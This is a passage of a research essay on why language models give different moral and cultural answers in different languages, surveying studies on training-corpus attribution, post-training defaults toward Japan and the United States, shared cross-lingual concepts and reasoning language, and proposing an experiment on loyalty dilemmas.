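Researchers would also need a scale for comparing texts. Nine raters were able to say which of two answers was more favourable to the Chinese government. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) sorted political documents by leaning and found about three left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. Loyalty would be harder to rate. If one answer told you to hide your friend from the police and another told you to go to the station with him, some readers would call the first more loyal, while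 others would say that a loyal friend wouldn't let him make things worse.

Loyalty to the state is an exception. One passage that Claude Opus completed word for word calls for legal staff who are loyal (*zhong*) to the Party, the country, the people and the law. Another, which it completed almost exactly, honours a young official who died while working to reduce rural poverty, and urges others to be brave in taking on responsibility. So scripted text might well affect a model's answers in Chinese about serving one's country or making sacrifices for duty, though it is less likely to affect advice about protecting a friend or contradicting a boss.

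### Tracing customs and moral answers to documents

Customs that have names are easier to trace. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, used OLMo-7B, an open model whose corpus anyone can search. They had it continue sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" for 110 cultures, 300 times each, and did the same for clothing. For each food or garment it named, they calculated

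score = (documents that link the item to the culture) / (all documents that mention the item)

A document counted as linking a culture to an item if it mentioned both close together and either was mainly about that culture or had a relevant passage about it. If an item's score for one culture was far higher than its scores for the others, the researchers concluded that the model had memorised the association. Memorisation explained 46% of the foods and 26% of the clothes. Many of the others, such as T-shirts, were so common in the corpus that the model gave them to everyone. The model also sometimes described Koreans wearing kimonos, because it carried over a garment it had memorised for Japan.

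All the prompts were in English, so these figures show how a model describes other cultures but don't explain why its answers change with the language. The method also needs a word to search for. "Kimono" is easy to find, but a story in which someone lies to protect a friend may contain no obvious search term.

Counting mentions may not be enough, even for things with names. Jain and Chopra suspected that the link between language and culture in their results depends on how much text about a culture the corpus holds in each language. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, tested over 58,000 Arab and Western names and other items in parallel Arabic and English versions. The models treated the two cultures more evenly in English. In Arabic, they struggled with some names that were frequent in the training text, because the same words had other meanings.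 Some of what looks like a preference for Western culture in Arabic therefore comes from ambiguous words and the way models split them into tokens.

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) came closest to tracing moral answers in several languages to training text. In *One Model, Many Morals*, they collected the explanations that OLMo-2-32B gave for its moral judgments in six languages and searched its training data for the same strings of words. Only about 3% of the tokens in English were part of a match, and the share was similarly low in the other languages, so the model was mostly composing its arguments rather than copying them. Most of the matching web pages were in the same language as the answer (97% for English, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish).

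These percentages are weak evidence that a model draws on Chinese texts when it answers in Chinese. The search looked for exact wording, which a Chinese sentence can only share with a page that contains Chinese. If the model had learned an argument from English philosophy and expressed it in Chinese, the search would have missed the source. Farid and colleagues also warn that a match doesn't show that a document caused a judgment.

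They also conclude that similar moral reasoning can arise from different texts. When they analysed explanations by ethical theory, the explanations mainly emphasised consequences in every language except Hindi, where duty came first. But those explanations came from another model, Qwen-3.5-27B, whose training data they did not search. So they haven't shown that one model reasons similarly in six languages while drawing on different texts for each.

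Farid and colleagues' results for loyalty in Hindi differed between two tests, so neither test should be relied on too heavily by itself. In translated dilemmas, models were more likely to approve of an action in Hindi when the text contained many words associated with loyalty, but less likely to do so in English, Chinese, Russian and Arabic. The other test used dilemmas written in each language and value scores from people who speak it. In that test, neither loyalty nor any other value significantly predicted the models' choices in Hindi.

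*VALUEFLOW* (2026) comes closest to collecting values from the corpus itself. It used a model to search Arabic, Chinese and Korean documents from CulturaX for passages that express any of 19 values from Schwartz's theory. The passages were meant for steering models, so collection continued until there were 10,000 in each language. Because of that quota, the collection can't show whether such passages are more common in Chinese than in Arabic.

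### An experiment on loyalty

A researcher could adapt the method of Waight and colleagues to the question about a friend who has stolen from his employer. Suppose 60% of a model's Chinese answers and 40% of its English ones put the friend before the law. The corpus explanation is that writers side with friends more often in Chinese texts than in English ones.

The first task is to collect passages in both languages in which someone has to choose between a friend and the law. Searching for situations, such as a friend wanted by the police or asking for a false alibi, would work better than searching for the word "loyalty", which has no single Chinese equivalent. The passages should come from an open corpus and include fiction, forums and news in similar proportions. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) points out that large web corpora mostly sort text by language and not by region, so the researcher would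 have to record where each page comes from to avoid treating Taiwan and mainland China as one place. Pages that match state-coordinated articles should go in a separate group, because otherwise the experiment might just detect political influence again.

Next, at least two native readers per language would label what each passage approves of: protecting the friend, persuading him to confess, reporting him, or nothing clear. They should also label some passages translated from the other language, without knowing their origin, to check that both teams apply the labels the same way. A program could then label the rest, but it would need calibrating separately for each language. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) describes classifiers tuned to match human readers' totals. Their totals came within 1% of the readers' on a whole corpus similar to the one the readers had labelled,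 but not on single languages.

The researcher would retrain one base model into at least three versions. One would get extra Chinese passages that side with the friend, another would get Chinese passages that side with the law, and a third would get Chinese passages about friendship without any such conflict. The passages should match in length, date and type of source. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) used survey data and Wikipedia articles about each culture to adapt models to cultural values, but an encyclopaedia's description of Chinese culture is a poor sample of what Chinese speakers write about their friends. The researcher should mix the new passages with ordinary text in both languages, since putting them last would give them extra influence. All three versions would then get identical post-training. Waight and colleagues retrained a model that fits on a single graphics processor,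 so a university could afford this experiment.

The test questions should be new dilemmas, such as what to do about a friend who cheated in an exam, each with about ten wordings per language. If a story was in the training text, the model might only repeat its ending.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Chinese and English texts side with the friend equally often | The proposed cause is missing, whatever the retraining shows |
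| All three versions change their answers in the same way | Any Chinese text about friendship has this effect, so the side it takes doesn't matter |
| Friend-first and law-first texts pull answers apart equally in both languages | The texts matter, but they can't explain a difference between languages |
| They pull answers apart mainly in Chinese | The corpus explanation is possible, if the effect is large enough |

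The size of the effect matters because the retraining exaggerates the contrast between Chinese and English texts. Suppose the friend-first version sides with the friend in 70% of its Chinese answers and the law-first version in 40%. That 30-point difference comes from training one version on texts that always side with the friend and the other on texts that never do. If real Chinese texts side with the friend 60% of the time and English ones 50%, the real contrast is only a tenth as large. If the effect is roughly proportional, it would produce a gap of about 3 points between the languages, compared with the 20-point gap to be explained.

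The effect may not be proportional, so a stricter test would train two small models from scratch, one on the Chinese passages as they are and the other on a selection of them that sides with the friend only as often as the English passages do. If the second model still favoured the friend in Chinese as much as the first, the cause of the gap would have to be something other than the side those passages take.

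## What changes the answer besides the training text in that language

A model could side with the friend more often in Chinese than in English even if Chinese and English writers sided with him equally often. Its developer may have shaped the answers in post-training, or the model may draw on text in other languages, or reason in one language and answer in another. Any of these can also hide a real difference in the training text.

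### Post-training

A fairly small set of example answers in post-training can override habits a model learned from trillions of words of text, and those examples can carry cultural assumptions unnoticed. *Pragyaan* (2025), a project that creates post-training data for Indian languages, classes as culturally neutral a reply that suggests pancakes, cereal, toast and scrambled eggs to a user who wants breakfast ideas. But this is an American breakfast. A model trained on thousands of such replies translated into Hindi would probably suggest cereal in Hindi, even if people who write in Hindi usually eat something else.

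Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, looked for defaults like this across 24 languages. They asked eight models 1,320 questions that named no country. For example, they asked what values shape family life and told the model to answer briefly and choose a place itself. Another model then listed the countries in each answer, and it was correct on about 98% of the 264 answers that the researchers checked by hand.

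The models mostly picked countries where the prompt language is official. Mentions of such countries equalled 66% of the number of questions asked, ranging from 31% in English to 83% in Assamese. Among other countries, Japan was mentioned most, followed by the United States. Five of the eight models mentioned Japan most, two mentioned the United States most, and Gemini mentioned them equally often. Even in English, Japan came up more often than the United States (2,893 mentions against 2,028, in 10,560 answers). But "obsessed" is too strong for most languages, since Japan came up in about 5% of answers on average outside Japanese, and in under 1% of those in Hindi. A model that picks Japan as an example also isn't necessarily giving Japanese advice.

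Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight base models with the assistants made from them, in English only, to find out when the lean arises. Mentions of Japan rose in all eight pairs, from 148 to 341 on average. The paper describes a similar rise for the United States, but its figures show an increase in four pairs and a decrease in the other four. Base models also failed to give a usable answer far more often than the assistants. Counting only usable answers, Japan's share rose from about 14% to 26%, while the United States' share stayed between 26% and 28%. So in these models, post-training mainly added a lean towards Japan to an existing lean towards the United States.

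OLMo's developers publish the model after each stage of training, which makes it possible to compare its answers between stages. The table gives the number of mentions in answers to the 1,320 English questions.

| Model | Country | Base model | After training on example answers | Final assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Japan | 64 | 130 | 163 |
| OLMo-2-7B | United States | 97 | 520 | 566 |
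| OLMo-2-32B | Japan | 61 | 361 | 221 |
| OLMo-2-32B | United States | 216 | 390 | 368 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Japan | 35 | 395 | 478 |
| OLMo-3-7B | United States | 186 | 212 | 171 |

The largest jumps came during training on example answers, and later training did little to reverse them. The two 7B models ended up leaning toward different cultures, so post-training does not always push in the same direction. The researchers did not trace the lean to particular examples. Because base models need a prompt with sample questions and answers, the researchers also gave that prompt to the assistants to check whether the format was responsible. The assistants kept much the same lean.

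In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages, with 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age. The models gave the American answer in 50% of responses to non-English prompts, compared with the 26% expected by coincidence because some countries share that answer. Assistants leaned further towards the United States than their base models did, although both received the same three sample questions.

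A plausible explanation from Mor-Lan and colleagues is that assistants try to be helpful by listing several answers, and one of the extras is usually American. When asked in Korean for "my" international phone code, one model listed Korea's, then those of the United States and Japan. Responses with a correct local answer and a needless American one made up 17.5% of the total. In another 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one. For example, a model that was asked in French when the constitution was signed gave the date for the US Constitution. Adding an American answer is a much milder fault than replacing the local one. All of the questions were factual, so it is only a guess that models do something similar when they give advice about families.

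Post-training can also hide a model's cultural leaning. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) put survey questions directly to three small assistants. Llama refused up to 30% of them, and Qwen gave a 5 or 6 out of 10 in 40% of its answers. They then turned the questions into dilemmas with two options, A and B, and used the models' scores for those two letters instead of their written replies. With this method, all three models leaned more clearly towards secular values and self-expression. It avoids the refusals, but post-training still affects the scores.

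### American values in Chinese models

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Chinese models answer more like Chinese people, as they should if the developer's country and its language determined a model's values. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether things like divorce can be justified. They corrected the ratings for response style, a factor that complicates Aksoy's scores, and then calculated the cosine similarity between each model's ratings and each person's.

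All 20 models were closer to the Americans than to the Chinese participants, even though the main analysis compared each population with the models' answers in its own language. The difference in similarity was about 0.18 on the questionnaire and 0.3 on the survey questions. Using a population's own language raised the similarity by only 0.017 on the questionnaire and 0.042 on the survey, and a country label raised it by about as much. Whether a model came from a Chinese company made no detectable difference on the questionnaire in the main analysis, and very little on the survey.

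The models' lean toward Americans on the questionnaire came from care, the moral foundation concerned with avoiding harm to others. Americans and models rated it highest, while Chinese participants gave it average ratings. On loyalty, the models matched neither population well. The average Chinese profile was itself slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, so some of the models' apparent lean may come from the measure. However, each of the 20 models leaned considerably further than the Chinese average did.

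Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, got a similar result for two DeepSeek models on Hofstede's survey. Both models' scores were closer to those of the United States than to China's in every condition, including Chinese prompts with a Chinese country label. But the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 came close to China's when the prompt was in Chinese, and GPT-4's were closer to China's than to those of the United States even in English. These distances are rough because the researchers shifted the scores to fit the range of the models they tested, so they would differ with another set of models. Still, the country where a model was developed seems to be a poor guide to its values.

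Haslett and colleagues speculate about three causes: the amount of English text in the corpora, post-training that rewards harmlessness (and so care), and training on the output of American models, which OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing. The third would make the effects of corpus and post-training harder to separate, because the results of one company's post-training would become part of another's training text. These explanations don't conflict with the retraining experiments on state media, which concerned opinions about governments rather than private morals.

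### Concepts shared between languages

A model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers called the hidden state. The program converts the final hidden state into scores for the next token. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) summarises a common account from research in 2024 and 2025, in which the early layers turn the input into concepts that several languages share, the middle layers work on those concepts, and the late layers put the result into the output language. Some of the evidence is causal. In one 2025 experiment, researchers transplanted the internal state for a concept between prompts in different languages and concluded that the concept did not belong to any one language.

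This could carry English-language views into Arabic. Suppose someone asks in Arabic about the friend who is hiding from the police. The early layers produce nearly the same hidden state as they would for the English question. If most of what the model has learned about friends and the police came from English text, the middle layers produce the advice typical of that text, and the late layers put it into fluent Arabic. The Arabic training text would then have supplied the grammar and vocabulary but little of the advice. That would fit what Rettberg suspected about Norwegian and what Barkin found in Indonesian.

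How close the shared concepts are to English is less clear. One popular tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final scoring step to a middle layer:

p = softmax(W h)

Here h is the hidden state at that layer, W is the table of numbers the model uses to score tokens at the end, and softmax converts those scores into probabilities. The result is roughly what the model would write if it stopped at that layer. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) used this kind of readout while models translated words between languages other than English. In Llama 2, which was trained mainly on English, the English word often kept a fairly high probability. The effect was weaker in Aya-23, a more multilingual model, and weaker still in Apertus.

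Bayazit and colleagues then examined ordinary text with a second method, which compares the hidden state with the patterns typical of each language. It gave much less weight to English, and more to the language of the prompt, than the logit lens did on the same hidden states. The two methods measure different things, since a hidden state can resemble those of Turkish text and still be easy to convert into an English word. They conclude that neither method reveals a single internal language. It is therefore too simple to say that the model thinks in English, especially for newer models with a broader mix of languages.

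Training on other languages can also affect how a model handles English. *Double Trouble* (2026) trained 40 small-scale test models, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages, and examined how they related English concepts such as "wedding dress" to one another. In all 32 comparisons, adding a second language changed these relations by more than the random differences between English-only models. A multilingual model's English answers, often used as a baseline, therefore don't reflect English text alone.

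Models could share the concept of a friend across languages and still reach different verdicts about what a friend deserves. One way to test this would build on a technique that Dang and colleagues used to change their models' choices:

h′ = h + αv

Researchers calculated a direction in a model's hidden state by averaging the differences between its hidden states for opposing options, such as a traditional and a secular one. Adding a multiple of this direction pushed the model towards one side. Shifting a model on one value also shifted it on another, so the models did not store the two independently. All the dilemmas were in English. A researcher could add a direction calculated from English dilemmas while the model answers in Hindi. If the Hindi answers shifted as much as the English ones, the two languages would probably share that value internally, and English text could influence the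 answers in both.

### Reasoning in one language and answering in another

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they can reason in one language and answer in another, as Piper noticed with Claude. *Language Matters* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that two of the larger open models it tested reasoned in a different language from their answer more than 90% of the time, usually in English. According to *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), developers often don't disclose which languages their reasoning examples were in. DeepSeek-R1 answers Hindi questions, though Marjanović and colleagues note that it was not trained to reason in Hindi.

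Reasoning in English can affect the question as well as the answer. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models sometimes make mistakes when they translate a question into English to reason about it. A model that turned *yiqi* into "loyalty" in its reasoning would lose the distinction between the two that a careful translator had preserved.

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on moral judgments, which varied the language of the story and the language of the reasoning separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reading stories in English blames the narrator in 45% of them when it reasons in English and 37% when it reasons in Chinese. When it reads the same stories in Chinese, the figures are 43% and 33%. Changing the reasoning language then moves the rate by an average of 9 points (8 and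 10), and changing the story language moves it by an average of 3 (2 and 4). An ordinary test, which changes both languages together, would compare only the 45% with the 33% and could not separate the two effects.

The real stories were 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. Nine models completed all four combinations of story language and reasoning language. On the Reddit stories, changing the reasoning language shifted the rate of blame by 7.2 points on average, and changing the story language shifted it by 3.5. The figures for the Chinese stories were almost the same. Models generally judged people more leniently in Chinese. The size of the shift varied a lot between models and was more than 20 points for Baidu's Ernie but less than 3 for Claude.

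The twofold difference in effect applies only to the overall rate. When Li and colleagues counted individual verdicts that changed, the story language and the reasoning language mattered about equally for most models, and on the Chinese stories the story language mattered more for four of the nine. Both therefore matter to a user with a single dilemma. Presumably the story language changes many verdicts in both directions, and these changes cancel out in the overall rate, while the reasoning language pushes mostly one way.

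The models' verdicts seem to have become milder without much change in which moral concerns mattered most. Li and colleagues estimated how much each concern in a story, such as care or loyalty, raised the chance of a harsh verdict. The ranking of concerns stayed similar across the four combinations, with an average correlation of 0.88. They nevertheless mention "genuinely different moral frameworks" in the two languages in their conclusion, based on selected examples. The ranking is better evidence because it uses all the stories. It also fits Farid and colleagues' finding that models' moral reasoning draws on the same broad concerns in every language, with some differences in emphasis, such as more attention to fairness in English.

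The leniency has other possible explanations. The prompt told the model it was a native Chinese speaker who thought only in Chinese, which is partly a country label, and Won and Hu found that such roles change a model's advice. The Chinese reasoning was also about four times shorter, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts. Some models often did not follow the instruction to reason in English. Among those that mostly did, the reasoning language had about 1.6 times the effect of the story language on the Chinese stories. Tam and colleagues avoided assigning a role by supplying the first word of the reasoning, such as "Okay" or "Primero", and having the model continue in that language.

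With that method, reasoning in the local language improved models' answers to questions about cultural knowledge by 1.0 points in Southern Europe and 2.9 in Oceania. These gains are small and confined to certain regions, though the paper's summary describes them as a benefit for cultural tasks. The larger gain in Oceania is also odd, since English is the main language of Australia and New Zealand.

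Making a model reason in Japanese does not necessarily make its judgments more Japanese. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) trained a model to reason in Japanese and tested it on everyday moral situations from Japan. It scored 86.7%, compared with 88.3% for the model it was based on. The initial reasoning examples were Japanese translations of existing ones about maths and code, so they contained little about Japanese culture. The model also did worse on moral situations written by English speakers, so Jinnai suspects that training on maths and code had weakened its social judgment in general.

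Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning changes values much. In *GYROval* (2026), a scenario-based test, models made the same choice with and without reasoning 90% to 97% of the time, and switching to Russian had no reliable effect. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found instead that step-by-step reasoning consistently moved models towards self-interest and values like security and tradition. If the *GYROval* result holds generally, the language of the reasoning can't matter much for most choices. But it may hold mainly for scenarios, since an earlier study by the same researchers asked direct questions about attitudes and found larger differences between languages than between models.

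### Translated text and weaker languages

Some of the text in a language is translated from another. An American advice column translated into Swahili counts as Swahili in the corpus but carries the columnist's views. A model could therefore draw only on Swahili pages and still repeat American opinions. The corpus would in fact lean toward those opinions, but that would be weak evidence of what Swahili speakers think.

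Models are also worse at some languages than others. On maths problems in Swahili, the four models that Tam and colleagues tested averaged 57% when reasoning in English and 26% when reasoning in Swahili. A model that makes more mistakes in maths when it reasons in a language may also make more mistakes about who owes what to whom in a family dispute. In the questions about unnamed countries, 31% of the Hausa answers were missing or unusable, compared with 2% of the English ones. Models also named fewer different countries in languages with less text in Common Crawl (a rank correlation of 0.84). Someone who saw only the Hausa answers might think that Hausa writers take little interest in the rest of the world, when the model may have had too little Hausa text to learn from.

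### Why the answers don't reveal the corpus

In an invented example, 70% of the Chinese texts about family disputes put family first, and 40% of the English ones do. Post-training pushes the model towards a shared answer that puts family first 30% of the time, whatever the language. If post-training has a weight w, the share of the model's answers that put family first is

a = ws + (1 − w)c

where s is the share in the post-training answer and c is the share in the corpus for that language. With w at 0.8, the model puts family first in 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 38% of its Chinese answers, and in 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 40 = 32% of its English ones. Corpora that are 30 points apart have produced answers only 6 points apart.

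Two quite different histories would give the same answers.

| Chinese corpus | English corpus | Weight of post-training | Post-training answer | Chinese answers | English answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 0.8 | 30% in both languages | 38% | 32% |
| 38% | 32% | 0 | None | 38% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 26% in Chinese, 14% in English | 38% | 32% |

In the last row, the corpora don't differ, and the whole gap comes from post-training that treated the two languages differently. Someone who sees only the 38% and the 32% can't tell which row they are looking at, so they can't work out the corpus from the answers alone. Asking more questions of the same kind would make the two percentages more precise but wouldn't help to choose between the rows. Real models don't average their influences this neatly, and shared concepts and the reasoning language would add more unknowns.

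Equal answers are no more informative than different ones. If the weight of post-training were 1, the model would put family first 30% of the time in both languages, however much the corpora differed. Both the corpora and the shared answer could still be biased.

### Comparisons that narrow the causes

Putting the same questions to the base model and the assistant is the easiest way to tell the three rows apart. In this example, the base model would put family first 70% and 40% of the time in the first row, 38% and 32% in the second, and 50% in both languages in the third. But base models are hard to question. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B gave no usable answer to 783 of the 1,320 questions in the study by Fernandez de Landa and colleagues. A base model's answers also reflect any transfer between languages, so they don't equal the corpus shares.

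Researchers would need to label passages from an open corpus to measure those shares, as in the proposed experiment on loyalty. If the Chinese and English passages differ by 30 percentage points but the base model's answers in the two languages differ by only 10, something in pretraining has narrowed the gap, and concepts shared across languages are a likely cause.

When a developer publishes the model after each stage of training, as with OLMo, a researcher can ask each version the same questions and see when the gap between languages grows or shrinks. If the gap appears only after the training on example answers, the next step is to examine those examples, starting with how many there are in each language and whether they are translations.

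Testing a model that reasons also requires asking each question in all four combinations of question language and reasoning language. If the gap between the two languages' answers disappears when the model reasons in English about both versions, it probably comes from the reasoning. If the gap remains, it must come from how the model reads the question or writes the final answer.

No published study seems to have combined these comparisons for questions about values. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues followed the training stages only in English, and Mor-Lan and colleagues compared base models with assistants in many languages but asked about facts. Apertus would be a good model to start with because its corpus is documented and it comes in both base and assistant versions.
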